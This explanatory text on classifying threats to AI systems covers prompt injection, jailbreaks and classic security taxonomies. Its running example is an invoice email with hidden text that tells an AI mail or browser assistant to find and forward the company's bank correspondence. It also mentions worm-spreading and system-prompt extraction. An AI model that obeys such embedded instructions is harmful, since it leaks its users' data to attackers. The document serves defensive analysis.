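# Taxonomies of threats to AI systems across deployment settings

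## Security terms and three ways to deploy an AI system

AI security is a branch of computer security that deals with software containing a machine-learning model, and with the data, money and accounts that such software can reach. Most of this software now uses a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The same model can be used in very different products. One company puts it behind a web form that returns summaries, another connects it to the staff's email and lets it send replies, and a third lets it operate a computer by looking at the screen and moving the mouse. An attack that spoils a summary in the first product can leak a whole mailbox in the second.

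Defenders classify what can go wrong using taxonomies, which have stated rules for assigning cases to categories. A taxonomy is useful if it separates cases that need different defences. For AI systems, much of the difference between cases comes from outside the model, in the *deployment setting*: the model's inputs, its memory, its authority to act, the interface it works through and the human checks on what it does.

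### The basic terms

An online shop can illustrate the security terms. The shop keeps a database of products, customers and orders, and visitors reach the shop through a website.

An *asset* is anything worth protecting. The shop's assets include its customer records, the database password, the money in its account and the ability to act in its name, for instance by issuing refunds. For a company that trains AI models, assets also include their weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves.

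A *threat* is a possible event in which someone or something harms an asset. For example, a rival might copy the customer list, or an employee might delete the order table by mistake. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines the term about as broadly, as "any circumstance or event with the potential to adversely impact" an organisation's operations, assets or people through an information system, which can include accidents.

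A *vulnerability* is a property of a system that makes an attack possible. If the shop's search box pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, the shop's code has a vulnerability. NIST's definition, which the archival research project InterPARES Trust reproduces, also includes weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls, so a help desk that resets the password of anyone who calls has a vulnerability too.

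An *attack* is a particular way of exploiting a vulnerability. Here, a visitor types a fragment of SQL, the language programs use to send commands to databases, into the search box. The database receives the shop's text and the visitor's text as a single string, with nothing to mark who wrote which part, and executes all of it. Programmers have known about this attack, called SQL injection, for decades.

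A *control* is a measure that prevents, limits, detects or repairs harm. The shop can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the text can never become part of the command. It can limit the damage by giving the search box a database account that can read only product data. Logs of odd queries help it detect an attack, and backups help it repair the damage.

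Finally, a *trust boundary* is a point where information or authority passes between parties that should not fully trust each other. There is one between the visitor's browser and the shop's server, and another between the shop and the company that handles its card payments. Defenders usually put controls at these points because they can still tell which side something came from.

### Instructions and data in one stream

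A language model has no such boundary inside it. An application that uses one typically works as follows.

1. The developer writes standing instructions, the system prompt. They might tell the model to summarise emails in three sentences.
2. The user adds a request.
3. The application fetches whatever the task needs, such as an email, a web page, a search result or notes from an earlier session.
4. It joins all of this into one long text, usually with markers that show where each part begins, and cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces about the size of a word or smaller.
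5. The model computes a likely next token, adds it to the end, and repeats the step until the answer is complete.

By the fifth step, the developer's rules, a stranger's email and the markers between them are all tokens in the same sequence. Developers can train a model to give more weight to the text after the system prompt's marker. This helps, but it is a learned tendency that no part of the software enforces the way a database enforces a parameterised query.

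Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's reference work on attacks against AI, trace many of the security problems of language-model applications to this missing separation. They compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that the comparison can mislead. SQL injection can be fixed, but the defences available for language models (detecting suspicious text, training models to prefer real instructions, marking which text is data) all try to impose a distinction on a technology that does not have one. An NCSC official quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* said "there is only ever 'next token'", so a complete fix may never arrive.

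NIST and the NCSC disagree less than it seems, because NIST's comparison concerns the cause of the problem and the NCSC's objection concerns the remedy. The NCSC would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with some authority that an outsider can trick into using it on the outsider's behalf, like a clerk who opens a safe because of a forged memo. If nobody can make the model immune to such tricks, the sensible thing is to ask what a tricked model could access or do, which depends largely on the deployment setting.

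Attackers can exploit the single stream from two positions. In *direct prompt injection*, the person addressing the model supplies instructions that override its intended ones. A customer might persuade a shop's chatbot to ignore its discount rules or reveal its system prompt. A *jailbreak*, the better-known term, is an attempt to get past restrictions on what a model may output, such as its refusal to help with something dangerous.

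In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads while doing its task. The attacker needs only what Vassilev and colleagues call resource control, the ability to change something the model will read, such as a web page, a shared document or an email. The attacker does not interact with the application directly, and the victim is often its user. The instructions may be encoded, placed in a part of a page that people do not see, or delivered in stages, with a short text that sends the model to another page for the rest. They can also be delivered through images and audio tracks, according to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI testing tools.

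One common case is hard to classify under these definitions. A user copies a stranger's email, including a hidden instruction, and pastes it into a summariser. Although the text arrives through the user's own input box, as in direct injection, it makes more sense to classify the attack by authorship and call it indirect. The user did not write the instruction and does not want the model to obey it, and defence depends on whether the user is the attacker or the victim. Respan, paraphrasing the current definition from the security non-profit OWASP, says indirect injection arrives in external content that the user neither wrote nor saw. A pasted email may well fail the condition that the user did not see it.

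Sources also use the basic terms inconsistently for prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* calls it a threat, OWASP's definition (in Respan's paraphrase) calls it a vulnerability, and the NIST glossary calls it an attack. NIST's term fits the definitions above. The vulnerability is the lack of separation between instructions and data, prompt injection is a way of exploiting it, and the threat is whatever harm follows, such as a stranger reading the company's mail. The distinction matters when counting incidents, because if a list has "prompt injection" and "data disclosure" as separate categories, it is unclear where to count an incident in which the first led to the second.

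### One email assistant, deployed three ways

A small company that uses an AI assistant for its email might receive an outside message that appears to be about an unpaid invoice. The message also contains text too small and pale for a person to notice, which instructs any AI reading it to find correspondence about the company's bank details and send it to an outside address. The effect of this instruction depends on how the company has deployed its assistant.

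**The summariser.** In this version, an employee pastes a message into a box and gets a summary back. This is a *standalone application*, a system that returns an output, such as text or a classification, and leaves action to people or other software. The model may well follow the instruction, but it can't search other mail or send any. The attacker can still spoil the summary. Vassilev and colleagues mention demonstrations in which hidden instructions made a system summarise its sources wrongly or suppress some of them. A summary that tells the employee to call a certain number about the invoice could do real damage, but only if someone makes the call. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 66 studies, makes the general point that many failures of a standalone model end at the output unless a person or another component acts on it.

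**The mail agent.** The company connects the same model to its mail server through tools, which are functions the model can call by writing a request in a fixed format. The surrounding software carries out each request, adds the result to the model's text and runs the model again until the task is done. An *autonomous agent* is a system in which a model chooses and carries out successive actions through tools. The employee asks the agent to deal with the morning's mail. It opens the invoice message, and if it follows the hidden instruction, it can find the bank correspondence and forward it before anyone looks. NIST's examples include forwarding mail to an attacker's inbox and a message that tells the model to send copies of that message to everyone in the user's address book, which makes the assistant spread a worm.

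**The browser assistant.** In the last version the model gets pictures of a browser window and answers with mouse movements and keystrokes. This makes it a *computer-use tool*, an agent that reads a screen and acts by mouse and keyboard, in a browser or on a desktop. The employee is already logged in to webmail, and probably also to the company's bank, its accounting software and its file storage. Nobody had to build a "send money" function for this assistant, because the bank's website has a button for it. The hidden instruction reaches the model as part of the picture, and this changes the attacker's craft a little. Text in exactly the colour of the background would disappear from a screenshot, whereas pale text, or words inside an image, would not. (Some browser tools read the page's code as well, and then even invisible text gets through.)

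| Property | Summariser (standalone application) | Mail agent (autonomous agent) | Browser assistant (computer-use tool) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of inputs | Text that the user pastes | Any message anyone sends, plus the results of its own tool calls | Whatever appears on the screen, including adverts and pop-ups |
| Memory | None once the summary is finished | Earlier steps of the task, and stored notes if the developer adds them | Earlier screens, plus the logins and history that the browser keeps |
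| Authority to act | None | The functions that the developer has connected | Nearly everything the logged-in user can do in a browser |
| Interface | Text in, text out | Requests in a fixed format to named functions | Pictures of the screen, mouse and keyboard |
| Human checks before an action takes effect | The user reads the summary and decides what to do | Only those that the developer builds in | The user may be watching; websites ask for confirmation, but the assistant can click "confirm" itself |

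How much harm the invoice message can do depends on the system's authority, but the interface row also matters more than it may seem. The mail agent's developer has a list of functions and can remove one or add a check before it runs. Clicks are harder to restrict this way because the software that passes them on receives only a pair of coordinates, whether the click is on "archive" or "transfer funds". Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what is on the screen.

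Attacks through memory work more slowly. If the mail agent keeps notes between sessions, a hidden instruction can end up in them. Respan points out that one successful attempt then affects every later session that reads those notes. The original message may be gone by then.

### Four borderline cases

Real products do not always resemble one of the three assistants. A chatbot with web search, for example, shows the user only text, as the summariser does, but anyone who can publish a web page can supply its inputs. Searching is also a kind of action, because requesting a web page sends out information in the address. Vassilev and colleagues describe a demonstration in which injected instructions made a model persuade the user to reveal their name. The model could then leak the name by requesting an address the attacker controlled.

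Such a chatbot is an agent if the model decides when to search. In some products, the software runs one search for every question and gives the model the results, so the model chooses nothing. In others, the model picks a query, reads the results and searches again, which meets the definition of an autonomous agent, though a weak one. A user would have difficulty telling the two kinds of product apart.

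A coding assistant that asks before each command is fairly clearly an agent, because it picks commands, runs them on the developer's machine and uses the results to pick the next. Its distinguishing feature is that the developer must approve each command. The developer usually doesn't check what the assistant reads, so text from other people's files and error messages can influence both the command it proposes and the reason it gives. The authority of a single installation can vary within an afternoon, from very little when the developer reads and understands every command to all of the developer's own when they approve everything by reflex.

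A computer-use tool can also run in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one and that the user deletes after the task. It has the same interface as the browser assistant but hardly any of its authority. There are no logged-in accounts to abuse, and deleting the machine erases the memory. The tool still has the files the user provided for the task and a network connection through which they could leak. If the user signs in to webmail inside the virtual machine because the task requires it, the tool regains most of that authority, and deleting the machine afterwards does not undo any emails it sent.

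With a team of agents, it is harder to decide what counts as the system. Suppose one agent reads incoming mail and writes a note on what each sender wants, while a second agent uses the notes to send replies. The first agent cannot send anything, and the second never sees a stranger's message, so each looks safer on its own than the mail agent. But if the hidden instruction ends up in the note, the second agent receives it as a message from a trusted agent, and the pair can do what the mail agent could. Baek and colleagues conclude from this kind of spread that defenders have to assess the complete system.

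The split can still be useful. NIST lists using several models with different permissions among the designs that reduce the risk, along with narrow, well-defined interfaces to untrusted data. A note with fixed fields (sender, invoice number, amount) leaves little room for a hidden instruction, but the boundary between the agents gives little protection if the note is free text. It is harder to say how well such teams resist attacks in practice. Of the 66 studies in the survey, Baek and colleagues looked closely at 22 that tested attacks and published code, prompts or other materials. Most of those 22 attacked single agents, though Baek and colleagues note that this describes their selection and not the whole field.

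### Classes or scales?

Baek and colleagues describe the path from language models to agents, and on to larger agent systems, as a progression in which autonomy, persistence, delegated authority and interaction all increase. This suggests that the three settings are positions on a scale. The borderline cases mostly fit this view, except that the properties do not rise together. The tool in the virtual machine acts with great freedom but can reach almost nothing, while the coding assistant can reach a great deal but has very little freedom if the developer is attentive. A single scale from harmless to dangerous would misplace both, so several scales are needed.

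Some properties, however, differ in kind rather than degree. Pictures of a screen and calls to named functions, for example, allow different controls. There is also at least one threshold, which is whether an output can take effect before a person has seen it. The summariser's output cannot, the mail agent's can, and the chatbot's can if it is free to request any web address. The three deployment types also overlap, since a computer-use tool is by definition a kind of agent.

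So the names are best treated as shorthand for common combinations of the five properties. They are convenient for discussing a typical product, but classifying a particular one requires checking its five properties. Other bodies divide the field differently. NIST's guidance on controls uses five use cases, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, labels its entries by platform.

### OWASP's line between component and actor

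The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes ranked lists of security risks that many companies use as a baseline. OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications in August 2026. It had released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, so it needed to settle which systems each list covers. In OWASP's September 2026 announcement, Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, said that AI is moving from models that generate content to agents that act, and that security has to put enforceable limits on what these systems can access, decide and do.

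Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the LLM list is for a model that is a component inside an application, while the agentic list is for a model that has become an actor. An actor can use tools, keeps memory between sessions, and affects other systems or people downstream. Respan gives the same three criteria in almost the same words, as does Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, from another security vendor. The three sources differ slightly on which list to use. Mend.io tells readers to move to the agentic list once the model is an actor, whereas Invicti and Respan report that OWASP wants people to use both, and Respan adds that many real incidents fall on the boundary between the two.

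Two of the four borderline cases are fairly clear. The coding assistant is an actor because it has tools, its actions have consequences, and the project files it edits persist even if the conversation does not. The team of agents is also an actor if someone assesses it as a team and it keeps some record between sessions.

How the other cases are classified depends on whether an actor must have all three marks or only one. The chatbot with web search has a tool, may have memory, and takes actions with few consequences. The computer-use tool in its virtual machine has a mouse and keyboard but, by design, no memory between sessions and few consequences. If an actor needs all three marks, the computer-use tool is a component, which is an odd name for something that may operate a computer unattended for hours. If one mark is enough, nearly every current chatbot is an actor, and the distinction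 separates few systems.

The three marks also leave out two of the five properties, human checks and the interface. The coding assistant therefore counts as an actor whether or not anyone reads its commands, and the mail agent and the browser assistant are classed together although one can reach a mailbox and the other a bank account. Mend.io partly addresses this by turning the marks into questions for each system a company runs: can it call tools, does it carry state between sessions, and what can it write to, with what downstream of that? The last question is more informative because it can't be answered with yes or no.

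Even OWASP's own lists do not strictly follow the division. Excessive Agency, the weakness that lets a system do damage when its model produces unexpected or manipulated output, ranks third on the LLM list, up from sixth. Infosecurity Magazine gives the causes as too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy, which sounds like a description of an actor. According to Invicti, the entry refers readers to the agentic list for such cases. Respan's example is an extension that only needs to read a mailbox but can also send from it. The same is true of the mail agent if the company only wanted it to sort messages. Without the sending function, the agent could still be fooled by the invoice message and give the employee a false account of the morning's mail, but it could not send out the bank correspondence through the mail server.

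## What conventional cybersecurity learned about classifying threats

Two careful people could use OWASP's distinction between component and actor and still classify the same product differently. Conventional computer security already had this difficulty with ordinary attacks in the 1990s, when organisations that collected reports of break-ins could rarely combine or compare them because each used its own terms.

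In *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, Howard and Longstaff (1998) tried to create a shared vocabulary for describing such incidents. Howard worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, and Longstaff at Carnegie Mellon University, whose CERT Coordination Center had helped victims of internet attacks since 1988. They developed their categories mainly from theory and refined them by classifying incidents reported to CERT.

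### Six criteria, and the trouble with lists

Howard and Longstaff wanted the categories of a taxonomy to be:

1. *mutually exclusive*, so that a case in one category belongs in no other;
2. *exhaustive*, so that every possible case has a category;
3. *unambiguous*, with definitions precise enough to leave the classifier in no doubt;
4. *repeatable*, so that different people classify the same case in the same way;
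5. *accepted*, meaning logical and intuitive enough for people to adopt them;
6. *useful* for learning something about the field.

They expected even a good taxonomy to fall short on some of these criteria, since it only approximates reality and incident data are often vague. The criteria can also conflict. For instance, a category called "other" makes any scheme exhaustive, but knowing that a case is "other" isn't very useful. Repeatability is probably the easiest to check, because two people can classify the same incidents separately and compare their answers.

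Plain lists of terms were a popular classification scheme at the time. Howard and Longstaff give an example with 24 entries, including viruses, password sniffing, dumpster diving and logic bombs (code that lies dormant until some date or event). They rejected such lists for several reasons. The terms overlap, since a virus can contain a logic bomb. Even if the terms were distinct, real attackers combine methods, so a single attack fits several terms and is hard to classify consistently. A complete list would be too long to use and still wouldn't show how its entries are related. People also disagreed about what the terms meant, including "virus".

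Some authors used shorter lists that sorted attacks only by their results, into corruption, leakage and denial of service (making a system unavailable to its users). Howard and Longstaff accepted that many individual attacks fit exactly one of these, but thought so few categories gave little insight.

### From attacker to objective

Howard and Longstaff's taxonomy treats an intrusion as a chain of seven steps. An attacker uses a tool to exploit a vulnerability and perform an action on a target. This produces an unauthorised result, which serves the attacker's objective. Each step has a short list of permitted values.

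An action and its target together make an *event*, which can be innocent, like an employee logging in. The five steps from tool to unauthorised result make an *attack*. An *incident* is a group of related attacks, for example ones that the same people carried out at about the same time. "Unauthorised" means that the system's owner or administrator did not approve, so the same action can be an attack on one system and routine on another.

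Suppose the online shop's administrator never changed the database's factory-set password. A criminal gets in with a program that tries common passwords, then downloads the customer records to sell them. This incident consists of two attacks.

| Step | Number of permitted values | Getting in | Taking the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 7 | Professional criminal | Professional criminal |
| Tool | 8 | Script or program | User command |
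| Vulnerability | 3 | Configuration | Configuration |
| Action | 11 | Authenticate | Copy |
| Target | 7 | Account | Data |
| Unauthorised result | 5 | Increased access | Disclosure of information |
| Objective | 4 | Financial gain | Financial gain |

The definitions settle some choices that people could otherwise argue about. Logging in with someone else's password is classified as "authenticate", not "bypass", because the criminal presents valid credentials. Taking the records is "copy", not "steal", because the shop still has them. If an attacker uses several tools at once, the classifier enters only the most sophisticated one.

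The table's vulnerability entry for the second attack is doubtful, however, because the criminal already has the administrator's rights by then and needs no new weakness to download the records. The table lists the unchanged password again, but another classifier might blame a database design that lets one account export everything.

The chain helps defenders plan their defences, because breaking it at any step keeps the attacker from the objective. The shop could change the password, block outside connections to the database or encrypt the records. After a real incident, the two ends of the chain are harder to identify than the steps between them. Investigators may find a login and a download in the logs, but they can rarely tell from these who was responsible or what the attacker wanted.

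*AVOIDIT*, a later taxonomy of attacks by Simmons, Ellis and colleagues, applied the chain to Slammer, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that infected 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. It listed the worm's tool as "script", although Howard and Longstaff's definitions put worms under "autonomous agent", a term that has nothing to do with AI in their scheme. It also listed two actions, and gave the vulnerabilities as "configuration" and "design". Slammer exploited a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than fits there. This is usually a coding error, so "implementation" would be the natural choice. A single example doesn't show how often classifiers disagree, but it does show that written definitions do not guarantee repeatable results.

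### One flaw with several categories

Bishop and Bailey's *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (1996) had already set a stricter standard, modeled on biology. An animal's kingdom, phylum, class, order, family and genus form an ordered list, or *tuple*, and two animals of the same kind always get the same tuple. Bishop and Bailey wanted a taxonomy of vulnerabilities to be a sequence of decision procedures, which are questions with a definite method for finding the answer. If the procedures are f₁ to fₙ, a vulnerability v gets the tuple (f₁(v), …, fₙ(v)). Each procedure must return exactly one value, so a vulnerability can have only one tuple, although many vulnerabilities can share it.

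Bishop and Bailey examined three existing schemes and found that none met this standard. One of their two test cases was a flaw in xterm, a program that gives users of Unix computers a window for typing commands. Xterm could save a record of the session in a log file that the user named. It also ran with the rights of *root*, the all-powerful administrator account, so it could write to any file on the computer. To prevent users from abusing this, xterm first checked whether the user had permission to write to the file. The attack exploited the moment after this check:

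1. The user asks xterm to add its log to a file that the user owns.
2. Xterm checks the file name and finds that the user may write there.
3. The user quickly replaces the file with a link to the system's password file.
4. Xterm opens the name that it has just checked, which now leads to the password file, and writes the session's text into it.

By choosing what appears in the session, the user can create an account with root's rights.

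One of the three schemes came from RISOS, a 1970s project on the security of operating systems, and had seven categories. The right category for xterm's flaw depends on the point of view:

- From the program's point of view, it is *inadequate serialisation*, because xterm checks the file and opens it in two separate steps, and something can change in between.
- From the attacker's, it is a *violable prohibition or limit*, because the attacker can change which file a name refers to when the system should control this. It is also an *exploitable logic error*.
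- From the operating system's, it is *inadequate authorisation*, because the system opens a file without confirming that it is the one xterm checked and that the user may write to it.

The category also changes with the level of abstraction. At the design level, one could argue that the attacker's program should never have been able to alter the directory containing the file, which would make the flaw a poor choice of initial permissions. This classification fails at the code level, because both programs run on behalf of the same user and Unix deliberately gives them the same access.

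The example shows that RISOS is not a taxonomy in Bishop and Bailey's sense, since one well-understood flaw can be put in several categories without anyone making a mistake. Another scheme might still meet the standard by fixing the point of view and the level in advance, for example by always classifying the code that a programmer would have to change. Bishop and Bailey ended with ideas for a more precise taxonomy.

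A unique category may also not be worth having, because different points of view can suggest different repairs. In this example, xterm's programmers could make it open the log file with the user's rights instead of root's, while the operating system's developers could provide a single operation that checks and opens a file. A scheme that allowed only one category would draw attention away from one of these repairs.

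### How, when and where a flaw arose

One way to reduce such conflicts is to classify each item along several separate dimensions. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) classified each of 50 published flaws by how it got into the system, when it got in, and where in the system it was.

The *how* category separates intentional flaws from inadvertent ones. Of the 50 flaws, 32 were inadvertent, such as a program failing to check its input. Ten were malicious, such as viruses, and 8 were intentional but not malicious, such as a feature for remote maintenance that also lets intruders in. The *when* category covers development, maintenance and operation. Developers introduced 38 of the flaws before the software's first release, 22 of them in its requirements or design. The *where* category covers the operating system, supporting programs,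 applications and hardware. The operating system contained 35 of the flaws. Landwehr and colleagues warned against generalising from these numbers, because they had picked the flaws for variety rather than at random.

The questions were chosen for their bearing on defence. If most flaws are accidents, more code review and testing should help. If the serious ones are mostly malicious, hiring more trustworthy programmers may be better. Combining two dimensions can suggest a more specific response. For example, if many flaws involve unchecked input and date from the design stage, developers should consider input during design.

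The three questions still don't guarantee unique answers. Landwehr and colleagues gave two of the flaws a secondary category, and some of their lists include an "other" class. Determining how a flaw arose can require knowing what a programmer intended. The xterm flaw fits their category for serialisation errors, which includes changes between a check and its use, but only if nobody left the gap there on purpose. The flaw's location still depends on the point of view, since it could be in xterm, a supporting program with special privileges, or the part of the operating system that manages files. However, the point of view now affects one answer instead of the whole classification.

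### Four schemes in use today

STRIDE, CWE, ATT&CK and VERIS are schemes that defenders commonly use today. Each was made to answer a different question, so they are not really competitors.

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised **STRIDE** at Microsoft in 1999 to help designers work out what could go wrong with a system. The name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can then prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). Designers typically diagram how data moves through the system, mark the trust boundaries, and consider the six threats for each part of the diagram. The categories overlap, since someone who impersonates an administrator also gains the administrator's privileges. This does little harm in planning, where missing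 a threat is much worse than listing it twice, but it would be a serious defect in a scheme for counting incidents.

The **Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)** catalogues the kinds of mistake that make attacks possible. It is maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, which lists the taxonomy by Landwehr and colleagues among earlier work. In *Introduction to Vulnerability Theory*, Christey and Harris (2009) define a *weakness* as a type of mistake and a *vulnerability* as one or more weaknesses in a particular product that let someone exceed their permitted access. CWE had almost 800 entries at the time, and the paper matches ten of them to a single ten-line program.

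Christey and Harris also give an example in which the right entry depends on the level of description. A program running with root privileges calls a function to drop them but does not check whether the call succeeded. CWE has one entry that fits this at the level of code, as an unchecked return value, and another that fits it at the level of the application, as an improper check for dropped privileges. By Bishop and Bailey's standard, this would be a flaw in CWE, but Christey and Harris suggest that describing the levels explicitly could help people understand weaknesses better.

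They also handle combinations explicitly. In one attack, much like the one on xterm, a program follows a planted link to the wrong file. They break this attack down into three weaknesses: a predictable file name, loose permissions, and a gap in time that the attacker can exploit. The attack needs all three, so a programmer who removes any one prevents it or makes it much harder. For this kind of flaw, a list of components is more helpful than a single correct category.

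**ATT&CK** is MITRE's catalogue of what attackers do. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes its two main levels. A *tactic* is the attacker's immediate goal, such as keeping access to a computer after it restarts, and a *technique* is a way of achieving it. Many techniques have more specific *sub-techniques*. The entries come from observed attacks, so the catalogue is not meant to be exhaustive, and Strom and colleagues advise against using it as a checklist. Some techniques, such as looking up a computer's network settings, are also things people do for ordinary reasons like fixing a bad connection.

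**VERIS**, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, describes incidents that have already happened. According to *Mapping Methodology*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre linked to MITRE, a VERIS record covers whose actions affected the assets, what the actions were, which assets they affected, and how. The possible actions include errors and environmental events such as floods, so VERIS can record accidents that have no place in ATT&CK. The Center has connected the two schemes but left out the VERIS categories for assets, because they do not describe an adversary's behaviour.

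The break-in at the online shop looks different in each scheme:

| Scheme | Question | Possible entry for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | What could go wrong with this design? | Spoofing of the administrator; information disclosure |
| CWE | What kind of mistake made it possible? | Use of default credentials |
| ATT&CK | What did the attacker do, and to what end? | Use of a valid default account, to gain access |
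| VERIS | What happened, to what, and who caused it? | External actor, hacking, server, loss of confidentiality |

None of these entries can replace another. The shop can learn what to fix from the CWE entry, which would be the same if nobody had ever broken in. The VERIS entry lets an insurer compare the incident with thousands of others, but it includes nothing about the password.

### How ATT&CK handles different environments

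ATT&CK began with Windows computers in company networks. Its first public version, from 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. As MITRE extended ATT&CK to other technology, it had to decide whether each new environment needed its own catalogue or only a label in the existing one.

MITRE ATT&CK classifies techniques by both domain and platform. Strom and colleagues define a *technology domain* as an environment with its own constraints, which attackers have to get around or can exploit. Each domain has a separate matrix, a table with tactics as columns and techniques below them. The three domains are Enterprise, Mobile and ICS (industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations). Within a domain, *platform* labels show where each technique works, and a technique can have several. Enterprise platforms include Windows, Linux and several cloud services. Defenders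 can filter the matrix by platform, and MITRE offers a ready-made view for Windows with 13 of the 15 Enterprise tactics.

| Domain, October 2026 | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 15 | 227 | 479 |
| Mobile | 12 | 78 | 47 |
| ICS | 12 | 78 | 26 |

These figures are from MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The October release also added techniques that involve AI to the Enterprise matrix, without creating a new domain for them.

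Labelling each entry with the platforms it applies to avoids repetition. Strom and colleagues considered making every sub-technique specific to one platform, but this would have produced several copies of the same entry, such as the misuse of default accounts on Windows, macOS and Linux. Separate matrices make sense if the attackers' goals differ. An attacker in a power station may want to stop a safety system from responding, a goal with no close equivalent on an office computer. The same reasoning could apply to AI deployment settings. A hidden instruction that works on both the mail agent and the browser assistant needs only one entry with two labels, unless the two settings give attackers substantially different goals. MITRE ATLAS also uses labels in this way.

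ATT&CK's categories also change over time. MITRE introduced sub-techniques in 2020 because some techniques had become very broad while others described one narrow behaviour. In April 2026, MITRE split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, which separates attackers who hide from those who damage the defences. Such revisions can make the categories clearer, but anyone comparing attacks from 2025 and 2026 by tactic has to reclassify the older ones first.

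### Trees and facets

A classification scheme that records several properties of a case can arrange them as a tree or as *facets*, which are independent dimensions. In a tree, the answer to each question determines which branches come next, and a case ends up at one endpoint. In a faceted scheme, the classifier answers every question separately, and the answers together describe the case.

Suppose a scheme for AI threats distinguishes 3 deployment settings, 5 kinds of attacker, 6 entry routes and 8 kinds of asset. With each treated as a separate facet, the scheme needs 3 + 5 + 6 + 8 = 22 definitions, and choosing one value from each facet gives 3 × 5 × 6 × 8 = 720 combinations.

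A tree that makes the same distinctions in this order has 3 branches at the top, then 15, then 90, and finally 720 endpoints. It has 828 positions in total, and each kind of asset appears in 90 of them. Adding a ninth kind of asset takes one new definition in the faceted scheme but 90 new endpoints in the tree. The tree is also easiest to search by whichever distinction comes first. Someone looking for attacks on credentials in any setting would have to collect them from 90 branches.

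Existing schemes also produce many combinations from a few definitions. The VERIS grid has 3 kinds of actor, 7 of action, 5 of asset and 3 of effect, so 18 definitions give 315 combinations. The Howard and Longstaff chain, read as seven facets, has 45 values and 258,720 combinations.

Most of those combinations will never occur, and some make no sense. Howard and Longstaff point out that "authenticate" normally goes with an account or a process, not a piece of hardware. Trees have an advantage here because they can include a question only where it applies. Landwehr and colleagues, for example, use a small tree inside their first dimension, which separates malicious from nonmalicious flaws only among the intentional ones. ATT&CK combines the two forms. Each sub-technique belongs to exactly one technique, as in a tree, but a technique can have several tactics and platforms as labels.

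Fifty incidents could fill at most 50 of the 720 combinations, or about 7%, which is far too few to reveal patterns across all four facets, so in practice an analyst would look at one or two facets at a time. Facets also don't solve the xterm problem by themselves, because every facet still needs a rule that gives each case one value.

### Several labels for one case

Many schemes drop that last requirement. VERIS, for instance, lets the person recording an incident choose one or more values for each of its four questions. This is useful because an incident can involve several people and several actions, and a rule that permits only one of each would force the classifier to leave some out.

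The break-in at the shop is such a case. The criminal was an external actor who hacked the database, and the administrator who never changed the password was an internal actor who made an error. A full VERIS record could list both actors and both actions, but these labels would not show who did what. The same four labels would fit an incident in which an employee hacked the database after an outside supplier made an error. The labels also don't show the order of events or which action mattered more.

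Counting also becomes harder because the categories are no longer mutually exclusive. If 60 of 100 incidents involve hacking and 50 involve an error, at least 10 involve both, and the shares add up to 110%. A reader who treats the shares as parts of a whole will be misled.

Repeatability suffers too, because analysts can now disagree about how many labels to use as well as which ones. One analyst might record the administrator's error and another might leave it out as background. If the example with four facets allows one or more values from each facet, the number of possible descriptions rises from 720 to (2³ − 1)(2⁵ − 1)(2⁶ − 1)(2⁸ − 1) = 3,486,105.

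Howard and Longstaff's distinction between attacks and incidents can avoid some of these problems. The classifier divides a complicated incident into attacks and gives each attack its own row, with one value per step, instead of giving the whole incident many labels. This preserves the order of events and the link between each action and its target. It also takes more work and requires knowing what happened at every step. If the shop started keeping logs only after the criminal had got in, its staff could describe how the criminal took the records but would have to guess how the criminal obtained the password.

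## Attackers and assets in each setting

Investigators often cannot tell who an attacker was, so sorting attackers by their position relative to the system is more practical than sorting them by identity. An attacker may use the system, write something it reads, supply a part of it, share it with the victim, or break into the computers it runs on. Designers can also consider each of these positions before an attack happens.

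### Goals, capabilities and knowledge

Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers by their goals, their capabilities and their knowledge. For generative AI, which includes language models, they list four goals:

- *Availability breakdown*: the attacker keeps other people from using the system. An email might tell a summariser to carry out a very long task before it answers.
- *Integrity violation*: the attacker makes the system work against its purpose and in the attacker's favour, for instance by producing a false summary.
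- *Privacy compromise*: the attacker obtains restricted information about the model, its training data or the documents it can read.
- *Misuse enablement*: the attacker gets past the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce.

Only the last goal is specific to generative AI. The victim may be someone with no connection to the system, such as the target of a scam that the model helped write.

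An attacker's capabilities are the things they can control. The sender of the invoice message has resource control, since the model will read the message. *Query access* means the attacker can send inputs and see the outputs. *Training data control* lets an attacker add or change some of the examples a model learns from, and *model control* lets them change the model's weights, for example through a service that lets customers train a model further. For predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts instead of generating content, Vassilev and colleagues also list *source code control*. Their generative list, which they do not present as complete, omits it, although an employee could edit the mail agent's program.

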